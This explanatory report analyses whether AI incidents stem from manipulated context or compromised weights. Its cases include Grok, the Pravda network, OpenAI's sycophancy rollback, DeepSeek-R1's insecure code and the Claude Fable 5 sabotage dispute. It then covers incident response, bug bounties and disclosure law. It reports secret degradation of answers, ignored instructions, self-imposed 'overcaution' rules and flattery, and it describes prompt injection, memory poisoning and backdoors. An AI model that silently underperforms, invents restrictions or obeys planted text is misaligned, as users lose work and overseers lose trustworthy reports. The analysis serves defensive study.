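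xAI also said that the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. It is right that the code was what changed, but the weights determine how a model responds to such instructions. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which describes a weight-level property. The missing experiment would give the same instructions and the same posts to other companies' models. If these had mostly refused to praise Hitler, then Grok's weights would have made the bad instructions much more harmful, even though nobody had tampered with the weights.

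A week after the incident, xAI reported that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler". Grok has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found posts about the scandal. The faulty code was gone by then, but posts about what it had caused were affecting Grok's answers through web search. Anyone who saw only the answer could reasonably have concluded that the July posts were in Grok 4's training data.

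### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people read them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, announced that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. NewsGuard had put 15 false claims spread by the network to ten chatbots, each as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers.

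Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda articles, which is strong evidence that those chatbots had found the articles by searching the web. The cause of the other answers can't be determined from the audit. The chatbot might have read a Pravda page without citing it, its weights might contain the claim, or it might have accepted the premise of a leading question. The word "infected" suggests that the falsehoods are now inside the models, which the audit doesn't establish.

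*LLM Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, *Harvard Misinformation Review*, 2025) reports much lower figures from a test of four chatbots on 13 questions. The chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, sometimes to warn about them. The references mostly came up on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots' search tools were filling gaps in the available coverage, and they found little evidence that Russia had successfully groomed the models.

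The two rates conflict less than they appear to, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to push, and two-thirds of its prompts either assumed the claim or asked for help spreading it. Its audit tested how chatbots behave under pressure, while the later study is better evidence of how they answer ordinary questions. The later study's explanation of the cause is better supported because it accounts for both the links and the concentration on obscure topics.

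It could still have affected the weights, though. If an average article contained 500 tokens (an assumption), 3.6 million articles would contain 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.012% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta reported for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues biased models towards false facts with 0.1% of the pretraining data, roughly eight times that share, but absolute numbers can matter more than shares. On the other hand, much of Pravda's output is duplicated text that a developer's filters should remove. The obvious next step would be to ask the same models the same questions with search switched off. NewsGuard could then repeat its audit on checkpoints that finished training before the network existed, to measure how often a model accepts these claims without any exposure to Pravda.

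### Planted web pages in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people who asked DuckDuckGo whether Donald Trump was dead got an AI search summary stating that he had died of rabies on June 7. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) traces this to a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, whose members post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI companies will collect them. One post claimed that Vice President JD Vance had given Trump rabies by biting him and had since died at the age of 205.

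AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed and regurgitated" the posts. "Absorbed" could mean that a developer trained the model on them, or that the summary software found them in a search and put them into the context. The second is much more likely, because the product summarises search results, the supposed event was only weeks old, and the answer had apparently been corrected by the time AdNews published its article on August 19. If the answer had come from the weights, a developer would have had to collect the posts, train on them and release a new checkpoint within about ten weeks, and then fix or replace it.

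A screenshot listing the summary's sources would nearly settle the matter, as would the same model's answer to the same question without search. AdNews provides neither, nor does it give the dates when the false answer first and last appeared. The article describes a language model repeating a bad search result in a confident tone, but the headline says that such groups are "lobotomising" AI systems, which implies lasting damage to the model.

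Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies use much the same technique to get their brands into AI answers, and that whether people call it poisoning depends on their perspective. Reddit had taken no action against the community because it considered the posts obvious satire. Planted jokes, advertisements and propaganda can all enter a model's context in the same way.

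A more expensive effort came to light in August. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an advertising firm used nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government, received through subcontracts, to create a website for a fake American think tank. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, and 73 of its roughly one hundred reports appeared within two days. *The Guardian* described it as an attempt to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

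The column then says that companies permanently keep whatever their chatbots take in from the internet, and that it becomes training data, where sources disappear. But a page that a chatbot reads to answer one question doesn't automatically become training data. The difference matters to the journalists the column advises because an answer based on a retrieved page often comes with a link they can check, whereas a claim the model learned in training usually doesn't.

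The known facts show that the site published a large amount of text intended to influence chatbots, but not how often any chatbot used it. To measure that, researchers would need to record which chatbots cited the site and how their answers changed after it appeared, with search on and off.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering. It praised bad business ideas and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI had finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, on April 25. The company responded with two fixes, which help show where the problem was.

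On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version was less flattering both before the update and after the rollback, which is good evidence that the new weights were responsible. The partial success of the prompt change shows that context could still moderate the model's flattery.

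People extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the first fix and published the differences. The older prompt told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", and the newer one told it to avoid flattery. An outsider who compared only these two prompts could easily have wrongly concluded that the whole episode was caused by a bad prompt that OpenAI had now removed.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked helpful. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The model had done well in automated tests and a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI also found that memory could make the flattery worse in some cases.

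OpenAI had given user ratings too much influence in an authorised training run. The users had honestly rewarded answers they liked, and nobody had attacked the model. OpenAI hasn't published the results of training the same model without the new signal, so it is less certain which change did the damage than that the damage was in the weights.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. The researchers ran the published weights themselves, so DeepSeek's servers, system prompt and filters couldn't have affected the answers.

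The study combined 50 programming tasks with 121 sets of added details and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts. The details, such as where the customer was based, did not change what the code had to do. Without these details, 19% of the model's answers had serious security flaws. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

That increase is less certain than it looks from the total number of prompts, because each set of details produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250, the increase would be about 8 points, with a margin of error of 7 points. CrowdStrike also tried 121 sets, so the worst results are partly due to chance.

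The refusals are more convincing. When the request came from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 declined to write the code 45% of the time, while Western models nearly always wrote it. R1 often worked out a complete plan in its reasoning and then refused anyway. A filter could have blocked the answer on DeepSeek's own website, but CrowdStrike's copy had no filter, so the refusal came from the weights.

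R1 behaves a little like a model with a backdoor, since an irrelevant phrase changes what it does. The experiment shows that this behavior comes from the weights, but not who caused it or why. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to comply with Chinese rules on political content may have taught it a negative association with certain names, which then affected the code it wrote.

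DeepSeek's training records and intermediate checkpoints could test this idea. If it is correct, the insecure code should first appear in the stage that taught political compliance. Outsiders could run an easier test on R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained in early 2025 to remove political censorship. If the refusals and the insecure code both disappeared in that version, they would probably have a common origin, though the result wouldn't show what DeepSeek had intended.

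### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) described the hidden safeguard that made the model less effective at AI development. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day. The safeguard covered work including pretraining pipelines, systems that spread training over many machines, and AI chip design. It could act on the prompt, the activations or the weights.

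Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect seems to have been concentrated, because if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been degraded. They were probably heavier users than average, which would make that share lower.

Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that an AI researcher could never know whether a given request had been affected, so an agent that seemed to be doing its best might be holding back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage", according to Fortune (2026).

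Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. Its explanation appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because it has to withstand users probing it. It said an invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and released sooner. Anthropic apologised for what it called the wrong tradeoff. Requests that triggered the safeguard would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. On June 11, Anthropic added a changelog entry to its *System Card* (2026) noting that an earlier version had described different safeguards.

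The cause is easier to establish in this case than in the others, because Anthropic published that it was intentionally making some answers worse and later confirmed it. The public still doesn't know which method it used on which requests, or the exact hour the last hidden limit ended.

### The accusations of November 2026

On November 24, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage research work "at every stage". The post had nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Schirano had also built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage", which sends such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. He also claimed that Claude, when confronted, would admit to a mistake but not explain it, according to Deccan Chronicle.

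Three days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse gave a more concrete account, with pictures from two image models trained on his own artwork. The one he built with Claude's help produced worse pictures after 24,000 training steps than the one he built with Google's Gemini Neon did after only 4,000. He then asked Gemini Neon to audit his other projects. It reported that Claude had damaged every one, and he says that removing Claude's changes made his software 1.6 times faster.

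The audit's specific findings, as Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) describes them, are mostly familiar programming errors. Claude had frozen the part of the model that responds to text, although Astropulse had told it not to. It hadn't saved the numerical form of each caption, so the program recalculated it at every step. The program also ran gradient accumulation four to six times per step. This technique, which adds up the gradients from several batches before changing the weights, is a normal way to save memory, but it makes each step slower.

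The speed-up is a real measurement, and ignoring a direct instruction is a serious fault. But neither shows that Claude was trying to cause harm, or that it behaves worse on machine learning than on other long programming tasks. The auditor was a competing model checking the code for faults, and it may have had information that Claude wrote it. A fairer audit would mix code by Claude, Gemini and other models, remove the names and have several reviewers grade all of it. The picture comparison also used only one training run for each assistant, and a second attempt at a project often benefits from what the developer learned in the first.

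Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper.AI, accused Claude of quietly adding rules that made an attraction-prediction model ignore users' stated preferences about skin colour, and of sabotaging another model that estimates IQ. If his account is accurate, Claude disobeyed a customer on ethical grounds and didn't say so. That would be a fault in Claude's behaviour, but it wouldn't fit well with the theory that Anthropic was holding back competitors' AI research.

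### Anthropic's answer

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied on X on the night of November 27 to 28. He wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that it makes mistakes that other agents may find. According to Cornelißen's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Arbus also acknowledged that Fable 5 had hidden limits in June, and said that they had lasted two days and that screenshots of the outdated system card had contributed to the new alarm. News reports also contributed. On November 27, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* (2026) described the hidden limits in the present tense, more than five months after Anthropic had announced their withdrawal.

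Arbus also pointed to a newer limit, which Anthropic disclosed when it released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic said it had restricted the model's progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Fable 5.2 is about as good as the earlier Opus 5.5 at work such as improving the design of language models or writing faster low-level programs for AI chips. Anthropic said the limit didn't affect ordinary machine-learning research or programming by agents, and that nothing interferes with these abilities while the model is running. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic承认限制直接加速AI开发的能力*, notes that a launch announcement can't show whether such a limit works as intended.

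Arbus suggested another cause for many of the complaints, which Anthropic calls "overcaution", where Claude writes rules for itself during a long task and then follows them too rigidly. He said this also happens outside machine learning, and in Opus 5.5, which didn't have the new training limits. He advised users to ask Claude to list the rules it had made and to delete any that weren't needed.

People have used the word "sabotage" for several mechanisms that act in different places:

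| Mechanism | Where it acts | When | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on Fable 5 | The prompt, the activations or a small fine-tune | About two days in June 2026 | A weaker answer, with no notice |
| Visible safeguards | The software refuses, or sends the request to another checkpoint | Since June 2026 | A message giving the reason |
| Research limits on Fable 5.2 | The weights, through authorised training | Since November 9, 2026 | Less skill at certain tasks |
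| Overcaution | A tendency in the weights, acting on rules that Claude has added to its own context | Several models | Claude obeys a rule that nobody gave it |

The June limits can't explain a developer's autumn work with Claude. Overcaution fits Kozloski's complaint fairly well and may explain why Claude ignored Astropulse's instruction, but it is an odd explanation for captions that a program recalculates at every step, where ordinary programming mistakes are more likely. Cornelißen reports that other developers on Hacker News, a discussion site, found Claude and OpenAI's Codex equally prone to clumsy decisions once a project moved beyond well-documented topics.

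Anthropic's denial that anybody trained Claude to sabotage work is also only a claim about the company's intentions. Cursor never intended Composer to make invalid tool calls, but training produced them anyway. The limits on Fable 5.2 could likewise have made it worse at ordinary machine learning without anybody at Anthropic wanting this. The boundary between restricted and harmless work is not sharp, and Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's own documentation says harmless machine-learning work can trigger the visible safeguard.

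### Confessions and a corrected experiment

Several complainants treated Claude's apologies as proof. Breunig compared questioning a model this way to "gotcha journalism", because models apologise so readily. Claude's logs are better evidence, since they may show when it adopted a rule or ignored an instruction.

In an experiment, Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, had Claude Code write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and compared them with those in PyTorch, a widely used library. In some runs, he told Claude that its code would help train a new model and that no human would review it. According to Huxiu, Claude took 42% longer in those runs and produced 25% fewer kernels that beat PyTorch's.

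A time limit of 1,200 seconds may explain why Claude seemed to do worse work when it thought nobody was checking. Another researcher pointed out that Du had overlooked the limit. Slower runs are more likely to reach it, and a run that is cut off can count as a failure even if its code would have been good. When Du repeated the experiment with 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Claude had also written about a quarter more code and run more commands after being told that nobody would review its work, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate slacking.

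The corrected result is good evidence that the message didn't cause a large drop in quality, but 36 tasks are too few to rule out a small one. Du also varied only what Claude was told, so a limit built into the weights would have lowered the quality of both sets of kernels and left no gap between them. Anthropic says kernel writing is one of the skills it held back in Fable 5.2, and this experiment couldn't have detected that.

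Testing the weights would require different checkpoints in the same context. Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 wouldn't do, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A researcher could instead give Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same set of ordinary machine-learning tasks and the same set of other programming tasks, many times each. If q is the average quality of the finished work, the quantity of interest is

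(q₅.₂ − q₅.₁ on machine learning) − (q₅.₂ − q₅.₁ on other programming)

A result well below zero would mean that the newer model had fallen behind specifically in machine learning, which is the effect an overly broad limit would have. A result near zero would be evidence against such a limit, though both models could still share a weakness.

Anthropic could investigate the individual complaints more directly. Arbus asked users to send their session IDs, which should let the company find out which checkpoint answered, whether a safeguard intervened and what rules Claude had written for itself. By the end of November, neither Anthropic nor its accusers had published a verifiable analysis of any complete session.

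## Incident response and disclosure for each kind of cause

A company often has to respond to an incident before anyone has analysed a complete session. If an agent is emailing customers' files to a stranger, somebody has to stop it within minutes, but a crossed comparison may take days. The first steps should therefore work whatever the cause and preserve the evidence. The repair then depends on whether the fault is in the context or the weights, and occasionally the company's legal duty to report the incident does too.

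### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government agency, advises responders to use reversible containment measures and prioritize stopping ongoing harm. For an agent, this usually means suspending the affected sessions and switching off its tools. If a plugin looks suspicious, the agency recommends disabling it and replacing any keys it could have accessed, since a stolen key still works after the agent has stopped.

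The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends copying the evidence, including the weights and the index that the retrieval software searches, before containing the incident. The quickest fixes can destroy evidence that hasn't been copied. Clearing an agent's memory deletes the planted entry, and restarting a server erases weights that an attacker altered in the server's memory.

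The framework's emergency measures depend on the software around the model. For a chatbot with memory, they include isolating sessions, resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. For a system that retrieves documents, they include quarantining the source.

One of the measures for a simple chatbot is to lower the temperature, which could backfire. Suppose the model is choosing between a harmful answer, which has probability p at temperature 1, and a harmless one. At temperature T, the probability of the harmful answer becomes

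p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts a 20% chance of a harmful answer to about 6%, but raises a 60% chance to 69%. This helps against occasional bad answers but makes things worse if an injection or a backdoor has already made the harmful answer the most likely one.

### Repairing the context and repairing the weights

Once the harm has stopped, the two repairs have little in common:

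| Stage | Manipulated context | Compromised weights |
|---|---|---|
| Save | The full text of the sessions, the memory and the retrieved documents | The checkpoint file and the copy in the server's memory |
| Contain | Isolate the sessions and block the source of the text | Withdraw the checkpoint from every product that uses it |
| Remove the cause | Delete the planted text and any notes the agent made from it | Restore a known-good checkpoint, then search the training data and the records of who could change the file |
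| Recover | Replay the task many times without the planted text | Test the restored checkpoint with the suspected trigger, or retrain if no clean checkpoint exists |
| Warn | Users whose sessions or memories contained the text | Everyone who runs the checkpoint or has built on it |

In both cases, the company should revoke any passwords and keys that the agent may have leaked.

When repairing the context, the company also needs to keep the affected sessions out of any data it later uses for training, a step that is easy to overlook. The Coalition for Secure AI calls it essential to be able to track which user inputs enter the training data.

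When weights are compromised, warning users may be the hardest step. A company can withdraw a checkpoint from its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight file that thousands of people have downloaded, quantized or fine-tuned. It also can't assume that fine-tuning removed the problem, because some backdoors survive training on clean data. A useful warning includes the hashes of the affected files and a note that models built from them will have different hashes.

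Many organisations can repair manipulated context but not compromised weights. Under the framework, application developers are responsible for managing prompts and context, and model providers are responsible for the model's robustness. A business that uses a model through an API can delete a planted memory within minutes. If the weights are at fault, it can only switch to another model version and report the problem to the provider.

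### Where the official guidance draws the line

The framework lists data poisoning as a data incident, backdoors as a model incident and prompt injection as a deployment incident, rather than dividing incidents mainly into context and weights. An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data causes both a data and a model incident, so responders need the steps for both.

The framework's sample playbooks, which are response procedures that software can partly automate, are more developed for manipulated context than for compromised weights. The one for prompt injection suspends the session if the instruction came from a user, filters the retrieved documents if it came from a web page, and takes the agent offline if it was in the agent's configuration. The one for poisoned training data scans the dataset for anomalies and sends the results to a person for review. It covers only detection,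 so a team that confirms the poisoning has to look elsewhere in the framework for the advice to roll back or retrain.

The playbook for planted memories recommends deleting or relabelling the bad records. If the attack affected the agent's planning, it also recommends that the team "retrain or reset agent state". Resetting the agent's state removes the planted text, but retraining the model leaves it in place.

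OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), written for security staff who may know little about AI, gives separate procedures for attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. This helps a company decide whom to call, but a supply chain can deliver either a poisoned checkpoint or an altered chat template, which need different repairs. In *Expect the unexpected*, slides for a NIST event, Google's Jolanda Kumakaw separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect the system, from AI incidents, which concern the model's output, though a prompt injection that makes an agent leak a file fits both categories.

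### What happens after the wrong repair

Suppose an email plants a false payment address in the memory of a company's AI purchasing agent. The company wrongly concludes that the weights were compromised and retrains the model. The agent reads the same memory in its next session and sends the next payment to the false address.

Even replacing the model might not help, because all six models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested usually acted on a false memory once the software had retrieved it for a related task. Some did so less often than others, so a company that switched models might see fewer bad payments and wrongly conclude that the weights were the cause. Retraining on recent sessions could be worse, because those sessions contain the false address. Boisvert and colleagues found that a model trained on records of a manipulated agent can become much more likely to follow the same instruction,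 so retraining could carry the problem from one agent's memory into the weights.

The opposite mistake is to clear the chat when the fault is in the weights. For example, the edited Nemotron agent downloaded an attacker's program after a "connection refused" error. A support engineer who assumes the server was malicious will start a new session, see the agent work normally because the error message is gone, and close the case. If that error appears in one in 10,000 sessions and the service runs a million sessions a day, the agent will still encounter the trigger about 100 times a day.

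Responders will naturally clear the session first because it takes little effort. That is sensible as long as they save a copy of the session and treat clearing it as containment. If the harm is serious, they can also switch to an older checkpoint at the same time, although it may lack recent safety fixes and a poisoned pretraining set could have affected it too. If they make both changes at once in the live service, they can't tell which one worked, so investigators should test each separately on saved copies.

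A single clean run doesn't show that a repair has worked, because the same prompt may produce something different tomorrow, as Microsoft notes in its guidance on AI incidents. If the agent misbehaved in 31% of replays before the repair, and the repair did nothing, ten replays would all be clean only about 2% of the time. If it misbehaved in only 2% of replays, the team would need about 185 clean ones for the same confidence.

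### Microsoft's severity classification

Software companies rate the severity of reported flaws to decide which to fix first and how much to pay the people who report them. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft listed poisoned data, tampered models and manipulated inputs as security threats, but gave them no severity levels. Microsoft added levels in 2023, and *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains the reasoning. Two of the new categories correspond closely to context and weights.

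Inference manipulation changes a model's response to individual requests without modifying the model. Model manipulation happens during training, when an attacker tampers with the data, the training code, the model's architecture or its training settings. Microsoft's existing rules already covered editing the stored weights of a finished model as ordinary tampering, so it belonged to neither category. A weight-level compromise could therefore count as model manipulation or as tampering, depending on whether it happened during or after training.

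A report of poisoning had to show an effect on the final model that would not have occurred without the poisoning. For a backdoor, this meant showing that it persisted into the final model and that specific inputs could trigger it. This standard is close to requiring a crossed comparison, and outsiders would find it hard to meet because normally only Microsoft would have a checkpoint trained without the poisoned data.

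Severity depends on impact. Microsoft currently rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating drops to Important if the user has to click something. The 2023 rules excluded manipulation that affected only the attacker, whether by poisoning or injection. A change to the weights was never automatically more serious than a change to the context. Microsoft (2026) said in May that its criteria for deciding which flaws to fix had not changed and that severity still depends on real-world impact and exploitability.

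The current classification no longer has a model manipulation category. In December 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for either model manipulation or inference manipulation in its Copilot assistant. According to the revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the company removed model manipulation from the awards on September 16, 2025, to match the classification. The history gives no other reason. The top listed award for inference manipulation in Copilot is now $8,000, although in March 2026 Microsoft still listed up to $30,000 for it in its Dynamics business software.

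Anyone who found a backdoor in Copilot today would therefore have to report it by its effect, for instance as an information leak, or as tampering if an intruder had edited the stored weights. Microsoft's programme also directs people who find vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI. Reports of two attacks that produce the same bad answer in Copilot could thus go to different companies, Microsoft for the software that assembled the context and OpenAI for the weights.

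### Bug bounties at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026, alongside its older one for security. It accepts reports of injections by a third party that hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds. The programme has no category for poisoned training data, but OpenAI may accept other flaws that directly harm users and have a discrete fix.

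The 50% rule means OpenAI doesn't have to investigate one-off answers, but it also excludes some attacks that are useful to an attacker. An injection that works in 20% of emails would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent ten such emails would have an 89% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Success rates for planted memories also vary widely between models, so the same attack could qualify against one model and not another.

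In early 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explicitly addressed both kinds of cause. Backdoors and manipulated training data were in scope only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data, so a backdoor that just made a model repeat a falsehood would not have qualified.

Google replaced those rules for AI products in October 2025 with a dedicated programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, but attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment are in scope. Many of these in-scope attacks begin with an injection, so the exclusion presumably applies to injections that affect only what the model writes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that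 the programme covers problems in which interacting with a generative AI system is integral. A planted memory that redirects someone's files should meet both criteria.

Anthropic limits its public programme to infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model responses, and asks people to email those to a separate address. It also excludes compromises involving an insider and attacks that hijack a software dependency, both plausible ways to reach the weights. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invite-only scheme for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

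| Programme | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreak | Poisoned or backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | In scope | Separate route for harmful content | No category of its own since September 2025 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | In scope if it works at least half the time | Out of scope | Case by case |
| Google | In scope if it changes an account or leaks data | Out of scope | Covered by the early 2025 rules if it changed an account or data |
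| Anthropic public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code only | Out of scope, with an invite-only scheme | Insider compromise excluded |

These bounty scopes are a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. Companies pay for flaws that an outsider can demonstrate on a live product and their engineers can fix. According to TechTarget, OpenAI made this argument about its original security bounty, saying that model safety issues are not discrete bugs. Poisoned pretraining data is even harder to demonstrate from outside, so its absence from a list is not evidence that the risk is small.

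### Taxonomies and CVE numbers

NIST classifies attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. This separates poisoning during training from injection during use, and gives government and industry a common vocabulary. ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques run by the nonprofit MITRE, has entries for poisoned training data, manipulated models and prompt injection, and another for poisoning an agent's context, which usefully gives planted memories their own name. By contrast, the bug bounty company 0DIN has a "Content Manipulation" class that covers both poisoning the training data and guiding a model to produce malicious code, so a reader can't tell from the label alone what needs repairing.

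A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a particular product, so that its users can tell whether they have fixed it. CVE numbers suit injections that work because of a flaw in the software around the model. For example, Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, an attack in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Fixing Copilot closed that route for all its users.

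A CVE number is less useful for a tampered copy of a model on a sharing site, because the original has no flaw to patch. People who downloaded the copy need its hash and location. A CVE number better suits a backdoor in a developer's official release, since every user of that version has it. There is a precedent in ordinary software, where the backdoor planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, received a CVE number in 2024.

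### When the cause changes a legal duty

Most reporting duties depend on the harm an incident causes. The Coalition for Secure AI lists several duties that an AI incident could trigger, including those under European rules on personal data, financial firms and critical infrastructure, and under the breach notification laws of all 50 US states. If an agent leaks customers' medical records, the company has to consider the same privacy laws whether a malicious email or a backdoor in the model's weights caused the leak.

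California's SB 53, which has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, is an exception. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

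Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice and one patient is injured. If an intruder altered the weights to produce that advice, the developer has to report it. If somebody planted the same advice in a document the model retrieved, the injury alone would probably not require a report, because nobody modified the weights, the developer may not have lost control of the model, and the law applies "catastrophic" only to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

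Poisoned training data falls between these cases. The attacker chose the documents, but the developer changed the weights in an authorised training run. The definition doesn't make clear whether that is an unauthorised modification. The developer would need legal advice, and would be wise to report the incident if anyone had been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's law closely, but its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. That leaves little time for a crossed comparison, let alone for retraining a model without the suspect data. A developer that wrongly blames the context could miss a reporting deadline because it would not realise it had a reportable incident.

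The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets the deadline for a first incident report by type of harm. Signatories have two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. The breach category covers the theft of weights and cyberattacks. It would probably also cover an intruder's changes to the weights, so if these led to a death, the report might be due within five days instead of ten. But a serious injection attack could also count as a cyberattack, so the EU deadline depends less clearly on whether the weights were compromised than California's reporting duty does.

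### What a sound public report should state

"Our AI was poisoned" doesn't tell customers whether to delete a memory, stop using a model or change their passwords. A report that lets them decide, and lets other people check the diagnosis, should state:

- what the system did, on which dates, and how often;
- which product and checkpoint were involved, with the file's hash if other people run it;
- whether the context, the weights or other software carried the behaviour, and the rates from the comparison that showed this;
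- how the change got in, and whether anyone had authorised it;
- how many people, sessions or downloads it affected;
- what the company changed, how it tested the repair, and what users still have to do;
- what the company doesn't know.

For the purchasing agent, a sound report might read as follows, with every detail invented:

> From March 3 to March 9, our purchasing agent sent 212 payments to the wrong account. An outside email had planted the account number in the memories of 41 customers' agents. We replayed one of the tasks 200 times in each condition. With the planted memory, the current checkpoint used the wrong account 124 times and the previous checkpoint 118 times. Neither used that account without the memory. We have found no evidence that anyone changed the weights. We have deleted the memory and 63 notes that agents derived from it, and we have kept the affected sessions out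 of our training data. Customers should check all payments from that week. We do not know who sent the email.

The rates are the most important part because they show that the memory caused the bad payments and that the older checkpoint was nearly as vulnerable. The checkpoints differ by 3 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10, so the company is right to say it found no evidence of altered weights rather than claim it has ruled them out.

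Anyone who reports compromised weights also has to decide how to disclose the trigger. Publishing it lets people test their own copies, but it also shows attackers how to activate the backdoor in any copy still in use. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the hashes immediately, give the trigger privately to known developers who built on the model, and release it publicly once they have had time to replace their versions. A report on manipulated context may expose customers' private information if it includes the full text of a session. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends removing personal data before sharing incident reports. The company should then repeat its replays with the edited text, in case the edits changed the result.

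Incident response and disclosure can begin before the final diagnosis. Within hours, a company can usually say what happened, when it began, how users can protect themselves, and that it hasn't established the cause. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI took four days to announce the root cause. If a first notice had left the cause open, xAI could have added it then without having to correct the notice.

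## How a wrong diagnosis distorts risk estimates

Companies use incident reports to decide what to repair and which risks to spend money on. A report that calls a planted web page a "poisoned model" makes readers think the attack reached everyone who uses the model, when it may have reached only those whose assistant opened the page.

### Estimating how many sessions an attack affects

For a product with S sessions a day,

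expected affected sessions = Σ (S × e × a)

where e is the share of sessions exposed to the attack, a is the attack success rate in those sessions, and the sum runs over the days until somebody repairs the problem. For an injection, the exposed sessions are those whose context contains the planted text. For a backdoor, they are those whose context contains the trigger.

With invented rates and 10 million sessions in a day, the results are:

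| Attack | Share of sessions exposed | Success rate | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected web page | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 5 |
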